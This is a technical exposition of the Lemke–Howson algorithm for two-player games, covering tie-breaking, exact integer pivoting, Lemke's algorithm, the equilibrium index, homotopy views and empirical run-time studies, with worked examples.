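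Some tie-breaking rules can make the algorithm cycle forever without finding an equilibrium. *Equilibrium Computation for Two-Player Games in Strategic Form III* (Oyama, 2016) gives a 3 × 3 game where this happens if the tied variable highest in the list of equations always leaves. The row player's matrix has rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0), and the column player's has rows (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 2). With missing label 1, the algorithm reaches x = (1/2, 0, 1/2) and y = (1, 0, 0) after three pivots. Six pivots later it returns to the same points with the same basic variables, so the loop repeats. The simplex method can also cycle, but it stays at one vertex because its objective never gets worse. In this game, both x and y change during the loop.

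Choosing the tied variable with the smallest index might seem safer. Oyama gives another 3 × 3 game in which that rule cycles.

### Settling ties with powers of ε

Lemke and Howson broke ties by treating the 1s on the right-hand side of Bᵀx + s = **1** as if they were 1 + ε, 1 + ε², and so on up to 1 + εⁿ, where ε is positive and as small as necessary. Each power of ε is far smaller than the one before, so these changes separate any ratios that would otherwise tie. They treated the equations for y the same way, with powers up to εᵐ.

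After some pivots, the constant for each basic variable has the form c₀ + c₁ε + c₂ε² + … . The lexicographic ratio test compares these constants the way a dictionary orders words, starting with the ordinary ratio, c₀/d. Among the variables tied for the smallest value, it compares c₁/d, then c₂/d if some are still tied, and so on until one remains.

A program never has to choose a value for ε. With all the variables on the left of the equations and the constants on the right, each power of ε goes through the same row operations as one of the slacks. The coefficient of that power is therefore the slack's current coefficient, which the program already stores. The test adds little work, and none when the ordinary ratios don't tie.

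When we apply the test to the modified example game, we leave out the powers of ε for the y equations because those equations produce no ties.

| Pivot | Enters | Ratios | Leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | x₁ | s₄: 1/3 + ε/3; s₅: 1/3 + ε²/3 | s₅ |
| 2 | y₅ | r₁: 1/3; r₂: 1/5; r₃: 1/6 | r₃ |
| 3 | x₃ | s₄: ε/3 − ε²/3 | s₄ |
| 4 | y₄ | r₁: 1/6; r₂: 1/12 | r₂ |
| 5 | x₂ | x₁: 1/4 + ε²/4 | x₁ |

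Because ε² is smaller than ε, s₅ leaves in the first pivot. The equation for s₄ becomes

s₄ = (ε − ε²) + 2x₂ − 3x₃ + s₅,

so in the original game s₄ is basic with value zero. The third pivot then brings in x₃ at value zero. It changes which variables are basic but leaves x at (1/3, 0, 0). In the fifth pivot x₂ grows to 1/4 and takes x₃ up to 1/6 with it. Setting ε to zero at the end gives x = (0, 1/4, 1/6) and y = (1/12, 1/6), the longer of the two paths above. If 1 + ε² had gone to the equation for s₄ and 1 + ε to the one for s₅, the run would have taken the shorter path.

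Von Stengel explains why the lexicographic test always picks a single variable and cannot cycle. Two variables could stay tied through every power of ε only if their rows of slack coefficients were proportional, and pivots keep these rows linearly independent. Every basic variable is therefore strictly positive for small enough ε, so the path is unique, as in a nondegenerate game, and cannot repeat itself. On the 3 × 3 game that cycled, the test stops after nine pivots, with the row player choosing row 2 with probability 2/3 and row 3 with probability 1/3, and the column player using column 2.

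This makes the algorithm work on every bimatrix game, and QuantEcon, a Python library for economics, uses the test in its implementation. But the test does not reveal the other equilibria of a degenerate game. For example, a run on the modified game returns one equilibrium without indicating that there is a segment of equilibria at row 1.

### Exact arithmetic with whole numbers

The ratio test has to determine which of two numbers is smaller and whether a number is zero. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits, can get both wrong. For example, if two payoffs should tie at 0.3 but a program computes one as 0.1 + 0.2, it stores that one as roughly 0.30000000000000004. The ratios then differ, so the program doesn't apply the tie-breaking rule.

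A worse error occurs when rounding turns a coefficient that should be exactly zero into a tiny positive number. That equation should not limit the entering variable. But if its constant is also close to zero, its ratio may be the smallest, and the program then divides the whole equation by a rounding error. After a wrong choice, the point may lie outside the polytope, and the proof that the path ends at an equilibrium no longer applies. Oyama also warns that small errors can accumulate over many pivots.

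Integer pivoting avoids rounding when the payoffs are whole numbers. Payoffs with finitely many decimals can be made whole by multiplying a player's matrix by a power of 10, which leaves the equilibria unchanged. The program stores each system as a tableau, a table of the coefficients with all variables on one side and the constants on the other. The entry in the entering variable's column and the leaving variable's row is the pivot entry. The update has three parts:

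1. Multiply every row except the pivot row by the pivot entry.
2. Subtract a multiple of the pivot row from each of these rows so that the entering variable's column becomes zero there.
3. Divide these rows by the previous pivot entry, which counts as 1 at the start.

For the equations for x in the original example game, the tableau changes twice.

| Stage | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | s₄ | s₅ | Constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
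| Start | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After x₂ enters | 8 | 0 | 12 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After x₃ enters | 8 | 0 | 12 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

When x₂ enters, the pivot entry is 4. The new top row is four times the old top row minus twice the bottom row. When x₃ enters, the pivot entry is 12. The bottom row already has a zero in the x₃ column, so the program multiplies that row by 12 and divides it by the previous pivot entry, 4. At the end, 12x₃ = 2 and 12x₂ = 3, so x₃ = 1/6 and x₂ = 1/4, as before.

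The division in the last part is always exact, because every entry of the tableau is, up to sign, the determinant of a square block of the starting tableau. Hadamard's inequality, a standard bound on determinants, therefore limits how long the entries can get. The tableau for a 20 × 20 game with whole-number payoffs up to 100 has no entries longer than about 54 digits. A 64-bit integer holds only about 19 digits, so exact pivoting generally requires a number type without a fixed length.

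Without dividing by the previous pivot entry, the answer is still correct, but the number of digits in the entries can double with each pivot. Nashpy's *The Lemke Howson Algorithm* skips this division in its worked 2 × 2 example, which does no harm over four pivots. One row there becomes (0, 10, 6, −2, 4), where every number could have been divided by the previous pivot entry, 2.

### The cost of one pivot

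The tableau for x has n rows and m + n + 1 columns, and the tableau for y has m rows and the same number of columns. A pivot updates nearly every entry of one tableau, using a few arithmetic operations per entry. In a square game with n strategies per player, each pivot updates about 2n² entries, and the two tableaus together store about 4n² numbers.

If each player has 1,000 strategies, the two tableaux hold about 4 million numbers, or 32 megabytes at eight bytes each, and a pivot updates about 2 million of them. A program can halve both the storage and the updates by leaving out the columns of the basic variables, whose contents are already known. Memory is therefore rarely the obstacle for a game of this size in floating point, and the running time depends mainly on the number of pivots. Exact arithmetic takes more time and memory per entry, by an amount that depends on the length of the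 integers.

### The linear complementarity problem

The two systems can be combined into one. Put x and y into a single vector z, and r and s into a single vector w, so that partners have the same position. Let M be the square matrix with −A in its upper right block, −Bᵀ in its lower left block and zeros elsewhere, and let every entry of q be −1. The conditions for a completely labelled pair are then

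Mz − w = q, with z and w nonnegative and zᵢwᵢ = 0 for every i.

For a general M and q, this is the linear complementarity problem, the wider class from the first section. In *Complementary Pivot Theory of Mathematical Programming*, Cottle and Dantzig (1967) called it the "fundamental problem" and showed that linear programs fit it too. For linear and quadratic programs, zᵢwᵢ = 0 is the optimality condition that a constraint's dual variable can be positive only if the constraint holds with equality.

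In the form above, z = 0, the artificial equilibrium, is always a solution, and a general-purpose solver could return it immediately. Cottle and Dantzig avoid this by describing the game in terms of losses. They subtract every payoff from a constant larger than all of them, so the loss matrices A′ and B′ are positive and each player wants to minimise. The equations become A′y − r = **1** and B′ᵀx − s = **1**. Now z = 0 would make the slacks negative, so only the Nash equilibria remain as solutions.

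### Lemke's algorithm

A general linear complementarity problem may have no ready starting point like (0, 0). In his 1965 paper, Lemke created one by adding an extra variable z₀ to every equation:

Mz + z₀**1** − w = q.

With z = 0 and z₀ large enough, every entry of w is positive. The algorithm lowers z₀ until some entry of w reaches zero. That entry leaves, its partner in z enters, and the complementary rule and the ratio test determine the rest of the path. Throughout, at least one variable in each pair is zero, and z₀ measures how much the equations have been relaxed. If z₀ reaches zero, the algorithm has solved the original problem.

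The path can also end without an answer, when the entering variable can increase forever without any basic variable reaching zero. The point then moves along an unbounded edge, called a ray. This cannot happen in Lemke–Howson because P and Q are bounded. Cottle and Dantzig give a four-variable problem that has a solution even though a complementary path ends on a ray, so ending on a ray does not in general prove that a problem has no solution.

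Lemke found conditions on M under which such a failure does mean that no solution exists. For every nonnegative vector u, uᵀMu must be at least zero, and if it equals zero, then Mu + Mᵀu must also be zero. If M meets these conditions and the problem is nondegenerate, the path reaches a solution whenever some nonnegative z and w satisfy Mz − w = q. The matrices that arise from linear programs and convex quadratic programs meet these conditions.

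Bimatrix games do not meet this condition, as Lemke pointed out. In the loss form, if the only nonzero entries of a vector u belong to the row player, then uᵀMu is zero, because M has only zeros in that player's diagonal block. But Mu + Mᵀu contains the entries of (A′ + B′)ᵀx, which are positive.

The failure occurs at the second pivot. When z₀ falls to 1, all the slacks reach zero at once. If the tie-breaking rule picks the slack for row i, xᵢ enters. But xᵢ appears only in the column player's equations, where increasing it raises the slacks, so it can increase without limit and the path ends on a ray, even though every game has an equilibrium. The same happens if the rule picks the slack for a column.

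Anyone who gives a game to a general Lemke solver therefore has to set it up differently. Cottle and Dantzig drop z₀ for games and construct a starting ray from the strategies themselves. They raise x₁ until every column's loss is at least 1, which leaves one column with no slack. They then make that column's variable in y large enough to satisfy the row player's equations, and lower it until the first slack reaches zero. From there the algorithm follows the Lemke–Howson path with missing label 1. Von Stengel credits Curtis Eaves (1971) with several other ways to solve bimatrix games by Lemke's algorithm.

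Lemke also proved that a nondegenerate problem has at most one solution if zᵀMz is nonnegative for every z, as in convex quadratic programs. The matrix of a general-sum game usually fails this condition. The example game has three equilibria, and the missing label determines which one a run finds.

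## Choosing the missing label, and which equilibrium it leads to

In a nondegenerate game, the user chooses only the missing label, and an m × n game has m + n labels to choose from. In the 3 × 2 example game, the five possible choices lead to two different equilibria.

| Missing label | Labels picked up, in order | Pivots | Equilibrium reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (row 1) | 4, 1 | 2 | ((1, 0, 0), (1, 0)) |
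| 2 (row 2) | 5, 3, 4, 2 | 4 | ((0, 3/5, 2/5), (1/3, 2/3)) |
| 3 (row 3) | 4, 1, 3 | 3 | ((1, 0, 0), (1, 0)) |
| 4 (column 1) | 1, 4 | 2 | ((1, 0, 0), (1, 0)) |
| 5 (column 2) | 3, 4, 2, 5 | 4 | ((0, 3/5, 2/5), (1/3, 2/3)) |

The row player does better in the mixed equilibrium and the column player does better in the pure one, so the choice of label can determine which player benefits. The game's third equilibrium, ((2/3, 1/3, 0), (2/3, 1/3)), does not appear in the table.

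### Pure equilibria are two pivots away

With missing label 1, the first move brings in row 1. The best response to row 1 is column 1, so x picks up label 4. The second move brings in column 1, whose best response is row 1, so y picks up label 1 and the path ends.

The same thing happens at every pure equilibrium of a nondegenerate game. Suppose row i and column j are best responses to each other. If the missing label is row i's, the first move takes x to row i, where it picks up the label of column j. The second move takes y to column j, where it picks up the label of row i, which was missing. Starting with the label of column j gives the same two moves in the opposite order. Every pure equilibrium therefore has two labels that lead to it, and running all the labels finds every pure equilibrium. (A user who wants only these can find them without pivoting, by looking for cells of the payoff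 table where each player's choice is best against the other's.)

Mixed equilibria have no such rule. In general, the only way to learn where a label leads is to follow its path.

### Restarting from an equilibrium

The algorithm can start from any completely labelled pair, including an equilibrium it has already found. In the hand-worked example, restarting from the pure equilibrium with missing label 2 follows the second path. That path ends after two pivots at ((2/3, 1/3, 0), (2/3, 1/3)), an equilibrium the algorithm doesn't reach from (0, 0) with any choice of missing label.

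This suggests a procedure for finding more equilibria:

1. Run the algorithm from (0, 0) with each of the m + n labels, and list the equilibria it reaches.
2. Restart from each equilibrium on the list with each label, and add any new equilibria to the list.
3. Stop when every label has been tried from every equilibrium on the list.

A program has to save the final equations of each run, because a restart continues from them.

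Varga (2012) points out in *Finding all equilibria reachable by Lemke-Howson* that if two labels lead from (0, 0) to different equilibria, a restart is certain to find a third. Suppose label 1 leads to E and label 2 leads to F. The path for label 2 that starts at (0, 0) ends at F, so restarting from E with label 2 follows a different path, which must end at an equilibrium other than E and F. In the example, E is the pure equilibrium, F is the mixed one in the table, and the restart finds the third.

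Restarts can find exponentially many equilibria. In the game from an earlier section, both players have n strategies and get 1 if they choose the same number and 0 otherwise. It has n pure equilibria, which account for all 2n labels, so every run from (0, 0) ends at one of them after two pivots. Restarting with the label of row i adds strategy i to both players' supports, or removes it if they already use it. Repeated restarts therefore reach all 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria.

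By default, Gambit, an open-source collection of tools for game theory, looks for all the equilibria accessible from the origin. A user can also tell it to stop after finding a given number.

### Equilibria that the search cannot reach

Restarts are often necessary even in very small games. *Enumerating the Nash Equilibria of Rank 1-Games* (Theobald, 2007) studies games just beyond the zero-sum case. In a zero-sum game, A + B is the zero matrix, which has rank 0. In a rank-1 game, every row of A + B is a multiple of a single row. A nondegenerate zero-sum game has only one equilibrium, so restarts are unnecessary. Theobald gives a 2 × 2 game of rank 1 in which the row player's matrix has rows (−28, −18) and (−8, −23), and the column player's has rows (10, 30) and (20, 15).

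Row 1 with column 2 is a pure equilibrium, and so is row 2 with column 1. Two of the game's four labels lead to the first and the other two lead to the second, so the first run cannot reach the third equilibrium, in which each player chooses their first strategy with probability 1/5. Restarting from either pure equilibrium finds it.

In other games, restarting does not help. Shapley's 1974 note reports one such game, a 3 × 3 example due to Robert Wilson, and Theobald gives its matrices in full.

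| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row 3 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has three equilibria. In each, both players use the same mixed strategy, which is (0, 0, 1), (1/3, 2/3, 0) or (1/6, 1/3, 1/2). Starting from (0, 0), all six labels lead to the first equilibrium, where both players choose their third strategy. For each label, one path joins (0, 0) to this equilibrium, so restarting from the equilibrium with any label leads back to (0, 0). The other two equilibria are connected only to each other.

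The missing label can't be changed partway along a path to get around this. A pair in the middle of a path already lacks one label, so dropping a different one would leave two missing. The label can change only at a completely labelled pair, which is where a restart changes it.

Here the search finds an equilibrium that gives each player 1 and misses the equilibrium (1/3, 2/3, 0), which gives each player 2. Theobald also showed that the same disconnection occurs in 3 × 3 games of rank 2, and left open whether it can occur in games of rank 1.

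A list of equilibria from this procedure may therefore be incomplete, even when restarts add no new ones. The documentation for the Gambit Project's *gambit-lcp* warns that the method cannot find some equilibria, and refers users who need all of them to a separate enumeration program.

### The index of an equilibrium

No label leads from (0, 0) to ((2/3, 1/3, 0), (2/3, 1/3)) in the example game, and the index explains why. Take an equilibrium of a nondegenerate game in which both supports have size p. Let A* and B* be the p × p matrices left after deleting the rows and columns that the players do not use. If both players' equilibrium payoffs are positive, as they are after the shift described earlier, then

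index = (−1)^(p+1) · sign(det A* · det B*).

Nondegeneracy ensures that neither determinant is zero, so the index is always +1 or −1. These are the values for the example game:

| Equilibrium | p | det A* | det B* | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ((1, 0, 0), (1, 0)) | 1 | 3 | 3 | +1 |
| ((0, 3/5, 2/5), (1/3, 2/3)) | 2 | 12 | −12 | +1 |
| ((2/3, 1/3, 0), (2/3, 1/3)) | 2 | 9 | 8 | −1 |

Every pure equilibrium has index +1, because p is 1 and both determinants are positive payoffs.

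To relate the index to the path, we assign each inequality a vector of the coefficients of the variables in its slack. In the coordinates (x₁, x₂, x₃, y₄, y₅), the inequality x₂ ≥ 0 has the vector (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The inequality 2x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 1 has slack 1 − 2x₁ − 4x₂, so its vector is (−2, −4, 0, 0, 0). At a completely labelled pair, exactly one inequality holds with equality for each label. Let D be the determinant of the square matrix whose row i is the vector of the inequality for label i. At (0, 0) this matrix is the identity, so D = 1. At an equilibrium, D equals (−1)^p · det A* · det B*, so the index is the opposite of the sign of D. By the same rule, (0, 0) has index −1.

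In the middle of the path, one label is missing and another appears twice, so one of the two duplicates takes the missing label's row. Each pivot then changes the sign of D. The pivot replaces only the vector in that row, so D is proportional to the rate at which that row's slack changes along the edge. The slack of the old inequality grows from zero and the slack of the new one shrinks to zero, so the two rates have opposite signs, and so do the two values of D.

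The next pivot drops the older copy of the duplicate label. To put that copy in the missing label's row, we swap the two duplicates. Swapping two rows reverses the sign of the determinant, so D becomes positive again before the next pivot, which makes it negative. With missing label 2 in the example game, the four pivots take D from 1 to −4, from 4 to −24, from 24 to −72 and from 72 to −144. The last value is det A* · det B* for the equilibrium at the end.

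Every run from (0, 0) ends at an equilibrium with index +1. A run restarted from such an equilibrium ends either at an equilibrium with index −1 or back at (0, 0). Because each path joins two points of opposite index and (0, 0) counts as −1, the equilibria with index +1 outnumber those with index −1 by exactly one. Any nondegenerate game with more than one equilibrium therefore has some that a run from (0, 0) cannot reach, whichever label is chosen.

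An equilibrium with index +1 may not be reached from any label either. Suppose two players each pick one of three numbers and win if they match. The equilibrium in which both pick each number with equal probability has index +1, but all six labels lead to the three pure equilibria, so reaching the equal mix requires two restarts.

We derived the index from the algorithm's path, but it does not depend on the algorithm. Any suitable map whose roots are the equilibria also defines an index. Wilson and Govindan (1997), in *Uniqueness of the index for Nash equilibria of two-player games*, showed that all such maps give the same index in a two-player game, and that this index agrees with Shapley's.

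### What an index of +1 means for the user

Suppose that instead of computing an equilibrium, the players keep adjusting their mixtures towards the strategies that currently have higher payoffs. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if play that starts close enough to it stays close and converges to it.

The two mixed equilibria of the example game respond differently to this kind of adjustment. If the column player uses column 2 slightly more often than at ((2/3, 1/3, 0), (2/3, 1/3)), which has index −1, row 2 gives a higher payoff than row 1, so the row player shifts to row 2. That makes column 2 better for the column player, and play moves further from the equilibrium. At ((0, 3/5, 2/5), (1/3, 2/3)), which has index +1, the same change makes row 3 better than row 2. As the row player shifts to row 3, column 1 becomes better than column 2, so the column player shifts back toward column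 1.

This difference holds under many other dynamics. Demichelis and Germano proved that essentially all dynamics give an equilibrium the same index, so many conclusions about stability do not depend on which dynamic the players follow. An isolated equilibrium with index −1 is unstable under any reasonable dynamic.

Whether index +1 is enough for stability is a harder question. Du (2026), in *A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium*, calls an equilibrium learnable if it is asymptotically stable under at least one dynamic that never moves in a direction of lower payoff. Josef Hofbauer announced in 2003 that the learnable equilibria of generic two-player games are exactly those with index +1 (the result may fail for exceptional payoffs), but he never published a proof. Du proved that index +1 is sufficient in generic symmetric games, where a single population plays against itself and the index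 is computed from its single payoff matrix.

This is a weak form of stability, because Du's proof constructs a dynamic to suit each equilibrium. The dynamic the players actually follow may not converge. Under the replicator dynamic, for instance, a strategy's share grows when its payoff is above average. Near ((0, 3/5, 2/5), (1/3, 2/3)), the push back described above makes play circle the equilibrium instead of settling on it.

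Some equilibria with index +1 are not learnable. In Du's 3 × 3 example, both players get 2 if they choose the same strategy and 1 otherwise. The equilibrium in which both players choose each strategy with equal probability has index +1, but any payoff-improving dynamic raises the players' shared payoff and so leads away from this equilibrium, towards the pure ones. These payoffs are exceptional, and Du's theorem suggests that changing them slightly would make the mixed equilibrium learnable.

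Index +1 also has a meaning that does not involve dynamics. *On Sustainable Equilibria* (Govindan, Laraki and Pahl, 2020) proved that an isolated equilibrium has index +1 exactly when it can be made the only equilibrium by adding strategies that do worse than the equilibrium strategies when the opponent plays the equilibrium. Earlier work had proved this for two-player games. The 2020 paper's example adds a third row and a third column to a 2 × 2 game with two pure equilibria and one mixed one.

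| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Added column |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | −2, 4 |
| Added row | 1, 0 | 4, −2 | −1, −1 |

The added row gives a higher payoff than row 2 against every column, and the added column gives a higher payoff than column 2 against every row, so no equilibrium uses row 2 or column 2. Once those are removed, row 1 gives a higher payoff than the added row against every remaining column, and column 1 gives a higher payoff than the added column against every remaining row. Row 1 with column 1 is the only equilibrium left, although neither added strategy is played in it.

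This cannot work for an equilibrium with index −1. The index depends only on the payoffs of the strategies in use, so adding inferior strategies does not change it. But the indices of all the equilibria sum to +1, so a game's only equilibrium must have index +1.

Lemke–Howson therefore excludes the equilibria that are certain to be unstable, although Kontogiannis and colleagues showed that finding any equilibrium with index +1 is hard in general. The index does not indicate how much the players earn. In Wilson's game, the equilibrium that pays both players 2 has index −1, and the two that pay them 1 have index +1. In a nondegenerate game, every equilibrium survives small enough changes in the payoffs, whatever its index. A training loop that calls the solver repeatedly will use whichever equilibrium the label selects, even if another would suit the trainer better.

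### Following a shrinking bonus

Lemke–Howson is also a homotopy method. Herings and Peeters describe these methods as starting with an artificial problem that is easy to solve and continuously transforming it into the problem of interest. For Lemke–Howson, the artificial problem is the same game with a bonus for using one pure strategy. This bonus is the subsidy from the hand-worked example.

Suppose the missing label belongs to row k, and add a bonus t to every payoff that the row player gets from that row. If t is large enough, row k is better than every other row whatever the column player does, so the only equilibrium is row k against the column player's best response to it. The algorithm tracks this equilibrium as t changes, until either t reaches zero or the row player stops using row k.

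Ickstadt, Theobald and colleagues (2025) state in *Nash equilibria in semidefinite games and Lemke-Howson paths* that a pair of mixed strategies has every label except possibly k exactly when it is an equilibrium of the game with some bonus t ≥ 0.

The bonus never rises in the hand-worked example, but it can in other games. One example is the 2 × 2 game in which A has rows (0, 0) and (1, 2), and B has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). With a large bonus t on row 1, the players use row 1 and column 1. When t falls to 1, row 2 becomes as good as row 1, and the row player shifts probability to row 2 until the two columns are equally good for the column player. The column player then shifts from column 1 to column 2. This raises row 2's payoff from 1 to 2, so the bonus has to rise from 1 to 2 to keep the rows equally good. The row player then drops row 1, and the path ends at row 2 and column 2.

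For every bonus between 1 and 2, this game has three equilibria, and the path follows the mixed one as the bonus rises from 1 back to 2. A method that only lowered the bonus could not follow the path past t = 1 and would have to jump to a different equilibrium.

Other homotopies use a different artificial problem. In one, the players make random errors, choosing better strategies more often than worse ones. The path starts where their choices do not depend on payoffs, so both mix uniformly. Kontogiannis and colleagues note that, in almost every game, following the path as the errors vanish also leads to an equilibrium of index +1.

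The homotopy view also makes it possible to extend the method beyond bimatrix games. Ickstadt and colleagues study semidefinite games, which include some games played with quantum information. In these games, a strategy is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues and with diagonal entries that sum to 1. If all the matrices are diagonal, the diagonal entries are ordinary probabilities and the game is a bimatrix game.

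Eigenvalues replace the labels. In a bimatrix equilibrium, each strategy has either probability zero or a payoff shortfall of zero. Here, the strategy matrix and a matrix of payoff shortfalls have the same eigenvectors, and for each eigenvector at least one of the two eigenvalues is zero. As the bonus changes, the equilibrium moves along smooth curves instead of straight edges. The curves meet where another eigenvalue reaches zero, much as edges meet at a vertex.

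A pivot can no longer jump between these points, so a program has to trace each curve numerically, taking small steps and correcting its position after each one. Where several curves meet, Ickstadt and colleagues use series expansions to work out which one to follow. They traced one small game by hand but left the details of a full algorithm to later work.

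## Estimating how long a run will take

The size of a game determines how much computation each pivot takes, but it is a poor guide to how many pivots a run will take. In the same game, a run may finish in two pivots with one missing label and take hundreds with another.

### Random games

For *An Experimental Analysis of Lemke-Howson Algorithm* (2008), Codenotti, De Rossi and Pagan implemented the algorithm and counted its pivots on games with independent, uniformly distributed payoffs. In about 7.5 million runs on games with 20 strategies per player, the most common length was two pivots and about three quarters of the runs took 34 or fewer, but 0.5% took more than about 200. Run lengths on games with 40 and 100 strategies per player had a similar distribution, with a larger mean and spread.

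A path to a pure equilibrium takes two pivots. In a random n × n game, each cell has a 1/n chance of being the row player's best choice in its column and a 1/n chance of being the column player's best choice in its row, so the n² cells contain one pure equilibrium on average. Two of the 2n labels lead to each pure equilibrium, so a run that starts from a random label finishes in two pivots with probability 1/n, or 5% when n is 20.

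Even and odd path lengths followed separate distributions, each roughly geometric after the first few values. Whether a length is even or odd depends on how the path ends. If the missing label belongs to a row, the length is even when the row has become a best response and odd when its probability has fallen to zero. The same holds for columns.

Codenotti and colleagues averaged over 100,000 games and found that the mean number of pivots grew roughly like a polynomial of degree seven in the number of strategies. A pure seventh power would multiply the mean by 128 each time the size doubled, taking it from a few dozen pivots at size 20 to more than a million at size 100. That seems too steep, given that they made 700,000 runs at size 100. The fit probably includes large lower-order terms, so extrapolating from it is risky. They could solve games with up to a few hundred strategies per player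 with the algorithm.

### Trying several labels

Codenotti and colleagues also ran the algorithm from every label in each game and kept the shortest path. In 100,000 random 40 × 40 games, the shortest path never took more than 12 pivots. Its mean length was about 2.8 pivots at every size, falling slightly as the games grew. Path lengths for different labels in the same game were only weakly correlated, so a larger game, which has more labels, has more chances of a short path.

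The figure of 2.8 is consistent with how often large random games have pure equilibria. About 63% have at least one, and the best label then takes two pivots. An overall average of 2.8 therefore implies that the best label averages only a little over four pivots in the other games. Four is the minimum for a mixed equilibrium, because each pivot brings in at most one strategy and each player needs at least two.

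Nobody knows the best label in advance, but there are two ways to look for it. One, proposed by Porter, Nudelman and Shoham, is to make one pivot on each of the 2n paths in turn, repeating until one of them ends. This needs a separate pair of tableaux for every label. With 1,000 strategies per player, the 2,000 pairs would take about 64 gigabytes.

Codenotti and colleagues proposed a cap instead:

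1. Run the first label for at most a fixed number of pivots.
2. If the path has not ended, discard it and start again with the next label.
3. If every label but one has failed, run the last one without a limit.

This search needs only one pair of tableaux and took fewer pivots on average than the parallel search. The best cap was about ten pivots and hardly changed with the size of the game. With a lower cap, more games need the unlimited last run, while a higher cap wastes pivots on long paths. With a cap of ten, the mean number of pivots grew linearly with the number of strategies, n. Linear growth is expected if a label's chance of finishing within ten pivots falls like 1/n, as its chance of finishing in two does, because the search then tries a number of labels proportional to n and spends at most ten pivots on each.

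On a workstation with 2.6 GHz processors, the capped method took 0.17 seconds for 200 strategies per player, 3.1 seconds for 500, 28 seconds for 1,000 and 58 seconds for 1,200. Since the time per pivot grows with n², the total should grow roughly with n³. Going from 400 to 800 strategies multiplied the time by 6.5, not far from the predicted factor of 8.

This rule can be slow if the last label has a very long path. In *Combining local search techniques and path following for bimatrix games*, Gatti, Patrini and colleagues (2012) try the labels in random order. When every label has reached the cap, they raise it and resume the saved paths. Their method needed a linear number of pivots on average in all but two of the classes of games they tested. They also proved that no other scheme of random restarts along Lemke–Howson paths has a better growth rate. Restarts help only if at least one label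 has a short path.

Capping the number of pivots also limits which equilibria a run can find. An equilibrium in which each player uses p strategies is at least 2p pivots from the start, so a run capped at ten pivots can only find equilibria in which each player uses five or fewer. A user who caps the run to save time may therefore get a mixture over fewer trained models than they wanted.

### Games with opposed payoffs

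Uniformly random payoffs are a poor model of an attacker and a defender, because one player's gain is unrelated to the other's loss. Codenotti and colleagues also tested covariant games, in which the two payoffs in each cell have a correlation ρ. At ρ = 1 the players have the same payoffs, and at ρ = −1 the game is zero-sum.

In 20 × 20 games, positive correlation shortened the runs, probably because it makes pure equilibria more common. Negative correlation made them much longer, with the mean peaking at ρ = −0.7, and led to equilibria with larger supports, centred a little below half the size of the game. In a 100 × 100 game, such an equilibrium is at least several dozen pivots away whichever label the user picks, so a cap of ten pivots would cut off nearly every run. Codenotti and colleagues concluded that such heuristics were unlikely to help on these games.

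The method of Gatti and colleagues did not achieve linear growth on two classes of games, one of which was random covariant games. A game between saved attackers and defenders probably also has negatively correlated payoffs, since a successful attack usually lowers the defender's payoff. The timings for uniformly random payoffs are therefore likely to be too short for such a game.

### A ceiling for small games

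The proof that the path ends showed that it never repeats a pair of vertices. In *Unit Vector Games*, Savani and von Stengel prove the stronger result that the path never returns to a vertex of P or Q after leaving it. A vertex x of P on the path has m labels, so any y paired with it must have at least n − 1 of the other n. The equations for n − 1 labels describe a line, which can contain at most two vertices of Q. On its first visit to x, the path moves from one of these vertices to the other, so returning to x later would require a third.

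The number of pivots is therefore smaller than the number of vertices of P and Q together. A theorem of Peter McMullen from 1970, the upper bound theorem, limits how many vertices a polytope can have. Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel (2026), in *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games*, give the formulas. For an n × n game with n even, each polytope has at most

(4/3) · C(3n/2, n/2)

vertices, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is 4,004 for a 10 × 10 game, so no run on such a game can take more than 8,006 pivots. For a 20 × 20 game, the ceiling is about 80 million pivots, which a program updating a billion numbers a second would finish in about a minute. For a 30 × 30 game it is about 900 billion, and by then it is no use as a guarantee.

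### Games in which every label is slow

For forty years after the algorithm appeared, nobody published a game in which every starting label leads to an exponentially long path. Savani and von Stengel (2006) constructed a family of such games in *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games*. The path depends only on which labels each vertex has, so they first chose two labelled polytopes and then derived the payoffs from them.

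For even d, 2d points on the curve (t, t², …, t^d) in d-dimensional space form the vertices of a polytope. Its dual, in which vertices and flat sides exchange roles, has 2d sides, as a d × d game requires. This dual cyclic polytope has as many vertices as the upper bound theorem allows, which makes a long path possible.

**The vertices as strings.** If we number the sides from 1 to 2d in the order of the points on the curve, we can write each vertex as a string of 2d digits, with a 1 for each of the d sides it lies on and a 0 for the rest. David Gale showed that a string with d ones represents a vertex exactly when every block of ones between two zeros has even length. This is because the d points marked 1 determine a flat surface, which the curve crosses at each of them. The points marked 0 must all lie on the same side of this surface, so the curve must cross it an even number of times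 between any two of them. Because d is even, the string can be read as a circle, with a block at the right-hand end continuing at the left.

This condition, called Gale evenness, makes the moves easy to work out. Removing a 1 leaves one block of odd length, and the new 1 goes at the far end of that block. For example, removing the first 1 from 11110000 leaves a block of three, so the next vertex is 01111000.

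Side k of the first polytope has label k. In the second polytope, labels 1 and d stay in place and each of the others swaps with a neighbour, so when d = 4 the sides have labels 1, 3, 2, 4, 6, 5, 8, 7. The artificial equilibrium is then the pair (11110000, 00001111). The only other completely labelled pair is (00001111, 11110000), an equilibrium in which both players use all their strategies, so every path must run from the artificial equilibrium to this one.

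Here is the path for d = 4 with missing label 1, shown after every second pivot.

| Pivots made | First polytope | Second polytope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 11110000 | 00001111 |
| 2 | 01111000 | 00011011 |
| 4 | 01101100 | 00110011 |
| 6 | 00111100 | 01100011 |
| 8 | 00011110 | 01100110 |
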